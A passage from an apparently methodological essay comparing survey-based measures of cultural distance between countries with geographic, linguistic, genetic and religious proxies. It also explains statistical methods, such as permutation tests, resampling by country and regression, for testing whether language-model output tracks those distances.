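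Some people skip survey questions. In the data that De Benedictis and colleagues used, 35% of answers in Yemen were missing for the question about whether homosexuality is justifiable, and 30% of answers in Algeria were missing for the question about signing petitions. If people who hold unpopular views are more likely to skip such questions, the remaining answers make the country look more uniform than it is. Researchers should check how many answers are missing for each question and repeat the calculation without the questions that have the most missing answers.

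### Differences within countries

These distances usually treat a country as one population, which suits the United States much better than India. The average CFST between regions is 0.11 in India, 0.09 across the European Union and 0.05 in China. On average, India's regions differ from each other more than India as a whole differs from the United States (0.093). Muthukrishna and colleagues included only regions with at least 100 respondents.

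Small samples somewhat exaggerate regional differences. Two random samples of n people from the same population have an expected CFST of about 1/(2n) because of chance. For samples of 100 this is 0.005, which is about half the 0.01 between American regions but far too small to explain the Indian figure. For national samples of 1,000 it is 0.0005.

A person's country may also be a poor guide to their culture. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* (Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues, 2024) examines a project that repeated psychology experiments in 36 countries. The project recruited participants from universities and an online job platform, and classified them by where they took part, even if they had grown up elsewhere. Students in different countries may resemble each other more than the general populations of those countries do. Comparing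 national survey distances with recipes posted online has the same problem, because the people who post recipes are not a random sample of their country.

### How much the measures disagree

Different survey-based distances can give very different rankings of countries:

| Measures compared | Correlation | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| Kogut–Singh (four dimensions) and CFST, from the United States | 0.41 | 17% |
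| Kogut–Singh (four dimensions) and CFST, from China | 0.01 | 0% |
| Kogut–Singh (six dimensions) and CFST, from the United States | 0.43 | 18% |
| Kogut–Singh (six dimensions) and CFST, from China | 0.37 | 14% |
| Model accuracy and CFST, from the United States | 0.76 | 58% |
| Model accuracy and CFST, from China | 0.63 | 40% |

Adding the two additional Hofstede dimensions, long-term orientation and indulgence, barely changes the agreement for the United States but raises the correlation for China from 0.01 to 0.37. China stands out on long-term orientation, which the original four dimensions leave out. A set of dimensions can therefore measure distances from one country fairly well but fail for distances from another.

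Model accuracy and CFST give different results even though Liew and colleagues recoded the answers in the same way and used one of the two survey waves behind CFST. Sweden is among the countries closest to China by model accuracy and Malaysia is among the furthest, but Malaysia is closer to China (0.156) than Sweden is (0.186) by CFST. Liew and colleagues suggest that religion explains Malaysia's position. Few people in China are religious, and in 69.5% of the comparisons with China, the question that helped the model most was about belief in God, the importance of religion or attendance at services. A model can identify someone's country from a few such questions, whereas CFST averages over all the questions in the survey. The model was also right at least 93% of the time in every comparison with China, which leaves little room to distinguish countries by accuracy.

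This disagreement limits how closely any proxy can match different survey-based distances. If two of these distances are uncorrelated, no proxy can have a correlation above about 0.71 with both.

CFST is the best starting point for most tests of AI because it uses the whole distribution of answers and does not depend on which other countries are in the sample. Researchers should calculate it for every pair of countries rather than relying on distances from the United States, and repeat the test with a measure that weights the questions differently, such as Spolaore and Wacziarg's sum. If the AI output concerns a particular topic, such as family life, a distance based on questions about that topic is also useful, provided researchers choose the questions before looking at the results.

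## How well the substitutes agree with survey answers

Geographic and linguistic distances agree only weakly with distances calculated from survey answers. In the most direct comparison, Muthukrishna and colleagues correlated each country's CFST from the United States and from China with its geographic, linguistic and genetic distance from the same two countries. The highest correlation for geography was 0.29, so geographic distance accounts for about 8% of the variation in cultural distance from the United States.

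### Correlations with CFST

The figures in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Proxy | Countries | Correlation with CFST from the United States | Shared variance | Correlation with CFST from China | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kilometres, largest cities | 74 | 0.21 (−0.01 to 0.42) | 4% | 0.25 (0.02 to 0.45) | 6% |
| Kilometres, capitals | 74 | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.44) | 5% | 0.25 (0.03 to 0.46) | 6% |
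| Kilometres, weighted (arithmetic mean) | 74 | 0.29 (0.06 to 0.48) | 8% | 0.26 (0.04 to 0.46) | 7% |
| Kilometres, weighted (harmonic mean) | 74 | 0.29 (0.07 to 0.49) | 8% | 0.27 (0.05 to 0.47) | 7% |
| Language tree | 40 | 0.14 (−0.17 to 0.43) | 2% | Too few data | – |
| Word lists (ASJP) | 67 (US), 65 (China) | −0.17 (−0.39 to 0.08) | 3% | 0.14 (−0.10 to 0.38) | 2% |
| Genetic distance, weighted | 74 | 0.21 (−0.02 to 0.42) | 4% | 0.37 (0.16 to 0.55) | 14% |
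| Genetic distance, largest groups | 74 | 0.17 (−0.07 to 0.38) | 3% | 0.38 (0.17 to 0.56) | 14% |

None of the linguistic correlations is distinguishable from zero. The correlation for word-list distance from the United States is negative, so countries whose words differ more from English were, if anything, slightly closer to the United States in their survey answers.

The intervals are wide because an anchored scale has only one distance per country. An 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.25 would require about 123 countries, but the whole dataset has only 80. The gap between 0.21 and 0.29 is therefore little evidence of a real difference. For the United States, population-weighted distances agree slightly better with survey answers than the others do, as expected, because a single pair of cities represents Canada and the United States badly. For China, the choice of distance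 makes almost no difference.

Geographic distance is a poor guide to cultural distance for some countries. The familiar exceptions are Australia (0.035) and Singapore (0.038), which are culturally closer to the United States than Mexico (0.077) or Guatemala (0.134) are. Within Latin America, the geographic order is almost the reverse of the cultural one. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay are more than 8,000 km from Washington and have cultural distances of 0.071 to 0.084, while Colombia is less than half as far away and has a cultural distance of 0.102. On the scale that measures cultural distance from China, Pakistan (0.240) is further away than all but three of the other 78 countries, although it borders China.

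The model accuracy of Liew and colleagues gives the same impression. By that measure, New Zealand is among the countries closest to the United States and Haiti is among the furthest, although Haiti is about 2,300 km from Washington and New Zealand is about 14,000 km away.

Linguistic distance also fails to match the survey answers. Norwegian and Swedish are Germanic languages, like English, but Norway (0.124) and Sweden (0.115) are further from the United States than Finland (0.072) or South Korea (0.092), whose languages are unrelated to English. The two countries closest to China are Vietnam (0.057) and South Korea (0.073), though neither country's main language is related to Chinese. Taiwan, where most people speak Mandarin, is further from China, at 0.092.

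Muthukrishna and colleagues found the mostly positive correlations reassuring because they wanted evidence that CFST measures real cultural differences. For that purpose, any tendency for CFST to rise with older measures helps. Using kilometres in place of CFST requires much closer agreement between the two.

### Borders and kilometres

An anchored scale uses only a small part of the available data, since 80 countries form 3,160 pairs and only 79 of them include the United States. Spolaore and Wacziarg used all the pairs they could. They ran a regression on 2,513 country pairs, with their 98-question survey distance as the outcome and genetic distance and seven geographic variables as predictors. The survey distance has a standard deviation of 33.0, which makes it possible to compare the effects:

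| Difference between pairs | Change in survey distance | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| The countries share a border | −34.3 | −1.04 |
| The countries share a sea or ocean | −12.0 | −0.36 |
| One more of the two countries is landlocked | −8.8 | −0.27 |
| One more of the two countries is an island | −3.3 | −0.10 |
| The countries are 1,000 km further apart | −1.1 | −0.03 |

Neighbouring countries are about one standard deviation closer in their survey answers than non-neighbouring pairs with the same values on the other variables. Distance in kilometres adds almost nothing to the model, and its coefficient has the opposite sign from the one expected.

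As in their regression for linguistic distance, part of the reason could be that distance in kilometres overlaps with differences in latitude and longitude, so we need to add the effects together. Each degree of latitude adds 0.108 to the survey distance, and 1,000 km north or south is about 9 degrees, which adds 0.97. The kilometres themselves subtract 1.09, so the total is −0.12, or practically zero. Going 1,000 km east or west along the equator gives a total of −0.44, which is also small. Distance in any direction therefore has little effect once the other variables are in the regression. However, one of those variables is genetic distance, which tends to rise with kilometres and may be absorbing some of their influence.

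The border effect helps explain the weak correlations for anchored scales. The average cultural distance from the United States is 0.052 for its two neighbours, Canada and Mexico, and 0.113 for all 79 countries. For China, the average is 0.125 for the six bordering countries in the data and 0.157 for all 79. Geographic distance therefore helps distinguish a few neighbours from the rest of the world, but almost all the countries on an anchored scale are not neighbours.

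Geography can track cultural distance much better over short distances. Handley and Mathew's study of four pastoralist ethnic groups in Kenya, *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, found a correlation of 0.93 between cultural FST and geographic distance, and of 0.63 for norms about raiding. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* notes that the groups cooperated less the further apart they were culturally. All four live by herding in the same part of Africa, so differences in wealth, climate and government can hardly obscure the effect of distance. But four groups provide few independent comparisons, and the result is weak evidence about countries on different continents.

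### Religious distance

Muthukrishna and colleagues did not include religious distance in their comparison. Spolaore and Wacziarg report only that linguistic, religious and survey-based distances are positively but not strongly correlated with each other.

The published American scale allows a rough check. Its 24 Muslim-majority countries have an average distance from the United States of 0.154, compared with 0.092 for the 45 countries where Christianity is the main religion. The count of 24 excludes Nigeria, where estimates of the Muslim share differ. An indicator equal to 0 for the 45 mainly Christian countries and 1 for the other 34 correlates with CFST at about 0.6, so it accounts for roughly a third of the variance, about four times as much as the best geographic measure.

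Religion also seems to matter on the Chinese scale. Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan, Thailand and Vietnam, where Buddhism or folk religion is widespread, have an average distance from China of 0.093. The average is 0.155 for the mainly Christian countries and 0.178 for the Muslim-majority ones. Geography probably doesn't fully explain the lower average, although all seven places are fairly near China. The mainly Catholic Philippines is nearer to Beijing than Thailand is, but its cultural distance from China is 0.229, compared with 0.104 for Thailand.

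These comparisons probably overstate how well religion predicts cultural distance. Many WVS questions are about God, prayer and religious services, so a religious proxy partly predicts answers about religion itself. Muslim-majority countries also tend to be in the same few regions, and many are much poorer than the United States, so region and income may explain some of their distance. Ghana (0.153), Rwanda (0.149) and the Philippines (0.144) are mainly Christian, yet they are about as far from the United States as the average Muslim-majority country. A proper test would correlate weighted religious distance with CFST across all country pairs, then repeat this without the questions about religion.

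### Genetic distance as a rival summary

Economists often use genetic distance in place of all these proxies. It uses the same formula as CFST, with gene variants instead of survey answers. For example, Spolaore and Wacziarg cite an early study in which the B variant of the ABO blood-group gene had a frequency of 10.2% among the English, 14.2% among the French and 28.2% among the Malagasy of Madagascar. For this variant alone, the genetic distance from the English is 0.004 for the French and 0.052 for the Malagasy. The full measure averages over many genes.

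Spolaore and Wacziarg use genes that have no known effect on survival, whose frequencies drift at random once two populations separate. For small distances,

genetic distance ≈ t / 2N

where t is the number of generations since the populations separated and N is the effective size of each, roughly the number of people who have children. Genetic distance is therefore a kind of clock. Those who use it as a proxy don't claim that the genes in question influence values. They rely on the same argument from inheritance as users of linguistic distance.

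To get from populations to countries, Spolaore and Wacziarg matched ethnic groups to genetic samples. They treated India, for instance, as 72% Indo-Aryan and 25% Dravidian, then calculated a weighted distance, as they did for languages. The result correlates with their survey distance at 0.27, but the correlation depends heavily on the topic:

| Survey questions | Correlation with genetic distance |
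|---|---|
| Politics and society | 0.30 |
| Perceptions of life | 0.25 |
| Religion and morals | 0.22 |
| National identity | 0.13 |
| Work | 0.07 |
| Family | 0.03 |

The figure for family is surprising because the argument for genetic distance depends on parents passing their values to their children. The distance for family uses only seven questions, so measurement error may explain some of the weakness.

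Giuliano, Spilimbergo and Tonon (2013) argue that genetic distance reflects geography rather than culture. Muthukrishna and colleagues say their own low correlations are consistent with this, and call the figure for the United States problematic because economists often use genetic distance as a proxy for culture. However, Spolaore and Wacziarg's regression is evidence against the objection. Without geographic variables, country pairs one standard deviation further apart genetically were 0.269 standard deviations further apart in their survey answers. With all seven included, the figure fell only to 0.255.

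Spolaore and Wacziarg describe a 2011 study in which Desmet and colleagues also found that genetically closer European populations gave more similar answers to 430 WVS questions. The relation remained after Desmet and colleagues controlled for linguistic and geographic distance.

The objection still has some merit, because kilometres, coordinates and borders are crude controls. They don't account for mountain ranges or how difficult travel was in the past, which could have kept populations apart both genetically and culturally. Whatever causes the correlation, its value of 0.27 makes genetic distance about as weak a proxy as geographic distance.

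### A comparison with Facebook interests

The weak agreement could in principle be due to problems with the surveys. If the WVS measured culture poorly, even a good proxy would not correlate with it. One way to check is to measure culture using a completely different source.

In *Expanding the measurement of culture with a sample of two billion humans*, Obradovich, Özak and colleagues (2022) used the interests that Facebook assigns to its users for advertising. For each country, they calculated the share of users with each of nearly 60,000 interests, such as a sport, a dish or a television programme. They compared the cosine distance between countries' lists of shares with other distances for 69 countries.

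The Facebook distances correlated with WVS distances at 0.54, a shared variance of 29%. They also correlated positively but weakly with geographic, linguistic, religious and genetic distance. Obradovich and colleagues calculated the confidence intervals using Mantel tests, which shuffle the countries many times to see how large a correlation arises by chance. This accounts for the dependence between pairs that share a country.

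Surveys record what people say about God or democracy, while Facebook data records what they click on. Because the sources are so different, their agreement suggests that both pick up real differences between countries that the proxies largely miss. Wealth might explain some of the agreement, since people in rich countries may share both values and hobbies. Facebook users are also not representative of their countries, and the company bans some topics from its platform.

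The same data may help explain why distance in kilometres is such a poor substitute. Obradovich and colleagues compared regions within Europe and found that nearly all had interests closest to those of other regions in their own country. Catalonia borders France, for example, but its interests were closer to those of every other Spanish region than to those of France or Italy. The only exceptions were Flanders in Belgium and County Donegal in Ireland, both next to borders that moved within the last 200 years. If culture changes abruptly at national borders, a measure that increases smoothly with distance cannot capture the change. Facebook interests may exaggerate this effect because people in the same country watch the same television channels and support teams in the same leagues.

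### Why the agreement is so weak

Several explanations are plausible, and it is possible to estimate roughly how much most of them matter.

A language tree puts many countries at or near the maximum distance and cannot rank them. This limits its correlation with CFST, but it can't be the main reason the correlation is low. Word lists give different distances to unrelated languages, yet their correlation with CFST from the United States is no better. Geographic distances don't bunch up countries this way, and their correlations are also low.

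**Measurement error.** Random errors in a measure lower its correlations with other measures. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the measure's reliability. Distances in kilometres have almost no random error, so only the survey distance needs correcting. If we treat CFST's correlations with Liew and colleagues' measure (0.76 for the United States and 0.63 for China) as its reliability, the best geographic correlation rises from 0.29 to 0.33 for the United States and from 0.27 to 0.34 for China. Geography then accounts for 11% or 12% of the variance in survey distance. Even if the reliability were only 0.41, which is CFST's correlation with the Kogut–Singh index for distances from the United States, geography would account for only about a fifth. Errors in the survey data therefore explain only a small part of the disagreement.

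The correlation with weighted genetic distance is 0.21 when the United States is the anchor country and 0.37 when China is. The correlation with word-list distance is negative for the United States and positive for China. The confidence intervals overlap, so chance could explain these differences, but they are a good reason not to rely on a single anchor. The results for geography are nearly the same with both anchors. A different anchor would probably not produce strong agreement, because Spolaore and Wacziarg's regression has no anchor and all its variables together still explain only 14% of the variance.

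**Income and institutions.** Countries can have similar values because they are similarly rich, even if they are far apart. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed WVS answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that countries with similar incomes per head held similar values throughout that period. Muthukrishna and colleagues tested a related variable, the Corruption Perceptions Index, on which rich countries tend to do well. Countries with less perceived corruption were culturally closer to the United States (r = −0.50 across 76 countries), a stronger correlation than for any geographic, linguistic or genetic distance.

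However, accounting for income does not make the proxies good substitutes for survey answers. If kilometres from the United States are unrelated to corruption, removing the influence of corruption would raise the geographic correlation only from 0.29 to 0.33. Correcting for measurement error as well would raise it to about 0.41, or 16% of the variance. For China, corruption hardly correlates with CFST in the first place (r = −0.15). Rich countries are also not always alike. Norway (0.124) and Qatar (0.176) are both very rich but culturally further from the United States than Zambia (0.083).

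**Change over time.** Values can change within a generation, while geographic distance is fixed and language trees barely change. When the WVS first surveyed Australia and Pakistan, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in children. In the most recent surveys, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. On this question alone, CFST between the two countries rose from 0.005 to 0.108, with no comparable change in their geographic, linguistic or religious distance.

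This was part of a wider trend. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries had moved further apart on 27 of 40 questions asked in every wave of the survey. The spread of national averages grew by 141% for whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 42% for the importance of obedience. On several of these questions, values changed a lot in Western countries and hardly at all in much of Asia and Africa. These findings weaken the argument that old cultural scores remain usable because countries tend to move in the same direction.

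Such changes are probably not the main reason for the weak agreement, since they should have made geography a worse guide to values over the decades. Jackson and Medvedev found that proximity is now more strongly related to similar values than it was in the 1980s, because countries in the same region have become more alike even as the world as a whole has diverged. Muthukrishna and colleagues used surveys from 2005 to 2014, so the same comparison with newer data might give somewhat higher correlations. This would be fairly easy to check, since Schimmelpfennig and colleagues have already recalculated CFST from the United States using later surveys.

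None of these explanations is enough by itself, and the two corrections that can be combined still leave more than 80% of the variance unexplained together. The simplest conclusion is that values depend mostly on things the proxies do not measure, such as a country's political history, its schools and how religious its people are.

### Combining proxies

Since each proxy measures something different, a combination should predict survey distance better than any one of them. In Spolaore and Wacziarg's regression, genetic distance alone explains 7% of the variance in survey distance. Adding the seven geographic variables raises this to 14%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37.

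The variables contribute very unequally to the explained variance. The published statistics imply that leaving out the border indicator would lower it by about 3.4 percentage points, leaving out the number of landlocked countries by 1.9 points, and leaving out distance in kilometres by less than 0.2 points. The result for landlocked countries is a reason for caution, because it is hard to see why having no coast would make countries' values more alike. It may only reflect which landlocked countries took part in the surveys, in which case it would not hold in another sample.

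Researchers without survey data can't estimate regression weights of their own. They could borrow weights from a published study or standardise each proxy and take the average. If two proxies each correlate with cultural distance at r and with each other at ρ, their average correlates with it at

r(average) = 2r / √(2 + 2ρ)

With r = 0.29 and ρ = 0.2, the average has a correlation of 0.37, so adding a second proxy that is as good as the first and mostly independent of it clearly helps. But if the second proxy has no correlation with cultural distance, the formula's numerator is 0.29 instead of 0.58, and the average's correlation falls to 0.19. Averaging kilometres with a linguistic distance could therefore easily worsen a measure of distance from the United States.

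Religion and a border indicator look like the most promising additions to distance in kilometres, although the evidence for religion comes from a rough comparison. A researcher who has survey data for some of the countries should use that data to choose the combination of measures, then test it on countries not used in the choice.

### Right on average, wrong for single pairs

Defenders of proxies can reply that Spolaore and Wacziarg's model predicts only averages, so a few striking exceptions such as Singapore don't refute it.

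This is a fair reply to anyone who argues from single examples. Whether it also explains the low correlations depends on how many independent values a survey measures. Suppose that half of all pairs in their model of sibling and cousin populations are siblings and half are cousins. If culture consisted of a single trait, the correlation between being cousins and being culturally further apart would be only 0.21, even though the theory is exactly right, because chance would account for all the remaining variation.

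With more traits, chance matters less because lucky and unlucky steps cancel out:

| Independent traits in the cultural distance | Correlation the model predicts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.56 |
| 98 | 0.90 |

Real data show some of this effect. The correlation between genetic distance and the difference in WVS answers averaged about 0.10 across 740 separate questions, and was 0.27 for the total difference over 98 questions. If those 98 questions measured independent traits, and ancestry worked as it does in the model, the correlation should be close to 0.90. A correlation of 0.27 is about what the model predicts for two independent traits.

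Survey answers are far from independent, since people who accept divorce also tend to accept abortion and homosexuality. The effective number of traits must therefore be much smaller than 98, though two seems too few because some topics are only weakly related. Chance can explain why Singapore or Pakistan is in the wrong place, but probably not most of the gap between a correlation of 0.27 and the correlation a good proxy would have. Much of that gap must come from influences outside the model, such as economic growth and government policy.

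With thousands of country pairs, a weak proxy can show that more distant countries tend to have more different values, but it is a poor basis for claims about a particular pair. At a correlation of 0.29, the proxy correctly ranks two randomly chosen countries by cultural distance from the United States only about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

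## How to test whether AI output follows cultural distance

To test whether an AI system's output follows cultural distance, researchers measure how much the output differs between each pair of countries and correlate those differences with a benchmark distance for the same pairs. A positive correlation means that the output tends to differ more between countries that are further apart on the benchmark. The strength of this evidence depends mostly on choices researchers make before they calculate the correlation.

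### Stating the expected difference

No single distance covers every way in which countries differ, so researchers should first write down which difference the output ought to show. This prediction should be specific enough to test, such as "Advice about raising children should differ more between countries whose people disagree more about obedience", rather than "The model should reflect culture". For some tasks the right prediction is no difference, since the safe dose of a medicine is the same in Norway and Laos.

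In *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024) surveyed 90 papers and found that none explicitly defined culture. Instead, 37 papers used region as a proxy for culture, 35 used language and 17 used both.

*CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) is a newer survey of 378 papers, more than half of them from 2025. The main proxy was language in 72.8% of the papers, a country or region in 22.2% and something else in 5%. Language's share is about twice that in the earlier survey, but this doesn't show that its use has doubled, because Chakraborty and colleagues recorded one main proxy per paper, searched mainly in a library of research on language technology, and kept only papers with a new dataset or method.

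Most of this work uses the proxy to define a group, such as "Spanish speakers", rather than to calculate a distance. This creates a similar problem, because a dataset that treats Spanish speakers as one culture combines Spain with Peru, much as a language tree puts the two countries at distance 0.

### Generating the output

The number of countries matters more than the number of pairs, as explained below, so it helps to include as many countries as possible. The available survey data limit how many can be included. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) studied how three language models represent 75 countries, but the latest wave of the World Values Survey covered only 43 of them.

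A test is also more informative if its sample includes pairs of countries on which the distance measures disagree, such as Australia and the United States, which are far apart on the map but close in values, or China and Pakistan, which are neighbours with very different values. In a sample of Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda, geographic distance, language, religion and survey answers all separate the same two clusters, so a model that can tell Scandinavia from East Africa will pass whichever measure is used as the benchmark.

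The prompts should be identical except for the name of the country. They should also ask for output in one language, as Carichon and colleagues' prompts do, because otherwise the distance between the texts mostly measures the distance between the languages. Researchers should delete the names of countries, nationalities and currencies before comparing the texts, because changing "Norwegian" to "Laotian" in the same story doesn't show any knowledge of culture.

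One text per country is not enough, because output also varies with chance and with the wording of the prompt. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave twelve models the ten survey questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map, using 30 wordings of the prompt and, separately, 10 random seeds (starting values for the random choices a model makes). For 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, the combined variation across seeds and wordings was larger than the spread between models. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between two countries.

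Nguyen and Ahmad compared models, but researchers can adapt the check to a test of cultural distance, which compares countries. They generate two batches of output for every country, with different wordings, and calculate all the distances separately in each batch. The correlation between the two lists of distances is the reliability of one batch. If it is 0.5, a true correlation of 0.40 with the benchmark will appear as about 0.28 (0.40 × √0.5). Low reliability alone can therefore make a model fail the test, and researchers can increase reliability by generating more output per country.

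A test should also count refusals. One of the twelve models, Llama 3.1 8B, refused to answer the questions about homosexuality and abortion in every wording. If a model refuses more often for some countries than for others, its remaining answers distort the picture of the topics on which countries differ most.

### Turning output into distances

If the model answers survey questions, researchers can apply CFST to its answers just as they would to people's. Free text needs a different measure. A common one is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two sets of texts:

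JSD = H(M) − ( H(P) + H(Q) ) / 2

P and Q are the two lists of word shares, M is their average, and H(P) = −Σ p · log₂ p is the entropy, which is higher when the shares are more even. Suppose one country's ingredient words are half rice and half fish, and another's are half rice and half beans. The average is half rice, a quarter fish and a quarter beans. Its entropy is 1.5 and each country's entropy is 1, so the divergence is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The divergence is 0 for identical lists and 1 for lists with no words in common.

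Short texts look further apart than long ones because a rare word may appear in one and not the other by chance. The test should therefore use the same amount of text from each country. Word counts also treat "aubergine" and "eggplant" as completely different.

Embeddings avoid this problem. They are long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so synonyms get similar numbers. Arif and colleagues used something close to an embedding, the model's internal state just before it begins to answer. They averaged the states for each country, subtracted the average over all countries and took the cosine distance between the results. Subtracting the average can change the distance greatly. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine distance of only 0.02, because both consist mostly of the shared 10. After subtracting their average, (10, 0), they point in opposite directions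 and have a distance of 2, the maximum.

A correlation measures whether the distances have the right pattern but ignores their size, so dividing every distance by 100 would not change it. It can therefore miss a fault that models do have, which is understating the differences between countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that the models' scores for all countries clustered tightly near the middle of almost all six value scales, while the real scores were spread out. Such a model could rank the country pairs perfectly by distance and still describe Swedes and Egyptians as having nearly the same values.

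Researchers should report the average distance between outputs for different countries next to the average distance between two batches of output for the same country. If the distance between countries is barely larger, naming the country has hardly changed the output. Where the same measure exists for people, comparing the model's results with theirs can also reveal whether the model exaggerates differences into stereotypes.

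### Choosing the benchmark

The natural benchmark for a claim about values is a survey-based distance, ideally CFST for all country pairs. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar test, which compares the similarity of a model's answers for each pair of cultures with the similarity of people's WVS answers for the same pair. In the survey data, the cultures fall into two groups, one of which consists of the United States, Canada, Great Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Australia and New Zealand. A model could therefore achieve a high correlation if its answers only separated these two groups. Repeating the calculation within each group would show whether the model's answers also reflect differences between cultures in the same group.

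The choice of survey used to measure cultural distance can change the sign of a result. *Extrinsic Evaluation of Cultural Competence in Large Language Models* (2024) reports rank correlations between the similarity of texts about different countries and the similarity of those countries' values. The correlation was small and positive with Hofstede's scores, but small and negative with the World Values Survey.

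Trying several benchmarks is good practice if researchers report all of them and name the main one in advance. Carichon and colleagues used five measures of difference between recipes, four benchmark distances and eight models, which makes 160 correlations. If none of the models had followed any of the distances, about eight of the 160 would still have been significant at the 5% level by chance.

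The same applies to choices about the model, such as which layer, or stage of calculation, to measure. Arif and colleagues fixed the layer before measuring the model's internal states. For Llama, the correlation with the survey was 0.34 at that layer and 0.51 at the best layer. Picking the layer after seeing the results would have made the model seem to match the survey much better.

For countries without survey data, a proxy may be the only option. To interpret the result, researchers need to know how well the proxy agrees with survey answers, which they can calculate from the countries in the sample that have data.

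### Pairs that share a country

A set of 75 countries has 2,775 pairs, and each country appears in 74 of them. If the output for Norway is odd, perhaps because the model wrote unusually long texts, all 74 of Norway's distances are wrong. The 2,775 distances therefore contain much less information than 2,775 independent measurements would.

An ordinary significance test treats the 2,775 observations as if they were independent. Any correlation above about 0.04 would then be significant at the 5% level, so almost every model would pass.

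Resampling by country gives reliable confidence intervals. A program draws 75 countries at random from the list of 75, putting each one back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the correlation over the pairs in this sample, then repeats the process at least a thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. When a country appears more than once, the program should leave out any pair it forms with itself, because a distance of 0 in both lists would push the correlation up.

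Resampling countries can give a much wider interval than treating country pairs as independent. Arif and colleagues found that the distances between countries in Llama and in Gemma correlate at 0.70, and resampling countries gave an interval of 0.62 to 0.78. Treating the 2,775 pairs as independent would have given roughly 0.68 to 0.72, which is a quarter as wide.

Leaving out one country at a time is a simpler check, and it also shows whether a single country is responsible for the result. With 15 countries, each removal drops 14 of the 105 pairs, or 13%. If the correlation disappears without Japan, the result depends on Japan and is weak evidence that AI output follows cultural distance.

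### Permutation tests

For a p-value, researchers usually turn to the Mantel test, which social network researchers know as the quadratic assignment procedure (QAP). It works as follows:

1. Calculate the correlation between the output distances and the benchmark distances.
2. Shuffle the country labels of the output, so that Norway might get all of Peru's output and Peru all of Egypt's, and leave the benchmark alone.
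3. Calculate the correlation again, and repeat the shuffle a few thousand times.
4. Count how many shuffled correlations are at least as high as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1.

The shuffle moves whole countries, so Norway's 74 distances stay together. Shuffling the 2,775 distances separately would treat them as independent, which is the same error the ordinary test makes.

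Arif and colleagues used 2,000 shuffles and report a p-value of 0.0005 for all three models. That is 1/2,001, the smallest value this number of shuffles can produce. It is good evidence against chance labelling, but it can't show which model did best. The correlations are better for comparing the models, at 0.34 for Llama, 0.28 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen.

### False positives from spatial patterns

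The Mantel test finds links between unrelated variables too often when both variables form geographic patterns. Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, generated pairs of unrelated variables that each changed gradually from place to place. A test at the 5% level should find a link in 5% of such pairs. With 50 places and the strongest patterns, the tests found a link in 25% to 40% of them. With 200 places, the figure rose to as much as 55%.

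Shuffling the countries can make a chance correlation look significant. Suppose that countries in the same region have similar values and also get similar output, for unrelated reasons. The data then behave more like half a dozen regions than 75 separate countries, and patterns across so few regions can easily line up by chance. The shuffle scatters each region's countries across the world, which removes the regional pattern from the output. The test therefore compares the real correlation with correlations for output that has no spatial pattern, and these are almost always lower than what two unrelated spatial patterns can reach.

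Many researchers try to solve this with a partial Mantel test. They remove the influence of geographic distance from both lists, correlate what remains and shuffle as before. Guillot and Rousset found that this barely helps. Subtracting a linear effect of distance leaves most of the spatial pattern in place, because real patterns are far more irregular. The partial test worked properly only when the spatial pattern was a simple trend, such as a steady rise from south to north.

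Their most realistic example paired the elevations of 196 places in Cameroon with an artificial variable. This variable was as patchy as the infection rate of a parasitic worm in the same area but was unrelated to elevation. The partial Mantel test still found a link in 27.5% of cases.

Tests of AI probably have the same problem, because neighbouring countries resemble each other both in their survey answers and in other things that could influence a model's output, such as news coverage. The simple Mantel test can still show that output varies with location, as long as the pattern of variation is much the same across the whole map, but it is unreliable for showing that output follows values.

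A better test than shuffling all the labels is to generate artificial output in which neighbouring countries are as similar as they are in the model's output, but which is otherwise random. Researchers can calculate the artificial output's correlation with the survey distance and repeat this a thousand times. If the model's output follows cultural distance, its correlation should exceed nearly all of these. A cruder version shuffles labels only within regions, which keeps the regional pattern but needs several countries in each region. Guillot and Rousset also recommend regression models that allow for similarity between neighbouring places.

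Arif and colleagues controlled for three geographic measures at once, more than most studies do: distance in kilometres, being in different world regions, and being in different subregions. The correlations with the survey fell to 0.25 for Llama, 0.23 for Gemma and 0.44 for Qwen. The p-values are probably too small because they came from ordinary shuffles. But the remaining correlations are fairly large, especially for Qwen, and the regional indicators should have removed much of the pattern that a partial Mantel test usually leaves.

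### Regression with several distances

A regression can include several distances at the same time:

output distance = a + b₁ · survey distance + b₂ · log kilometres + b₃ · linguistic distance + cᵢ + cⱼ + error

The coefficient b₁ measures how much the output differs between countries with different values when the other distances are equal. The terms cᵢ and cⱼ are effects for the two countries in the pair. They account for anything that makes one country's output unusual, such as Norway's long texts. These terms matter because Harzing found that the characteristics of individual countries can explain results that researchers attribute to distance.

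Pairs that share a country still have related errors, so the p-values should come from a version of QAP designed for regression or from resampling countries. If CFST, the survey distance, is a noisy measure of values, b₁ will be too small and b₂, the coefficient on kilometres, will include part of the effect of values. A positive b₂ is therefore weak evidence that the model uses geography instead of culture.

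### What a correlation with a proxy implies

Arif and colleagues found that kilometres correlate at 0.25 with survey distance across their 903 country pairs. If a model's output correlates at 0.30 with kilometres, that output does not necessarily follow survey distance at all.

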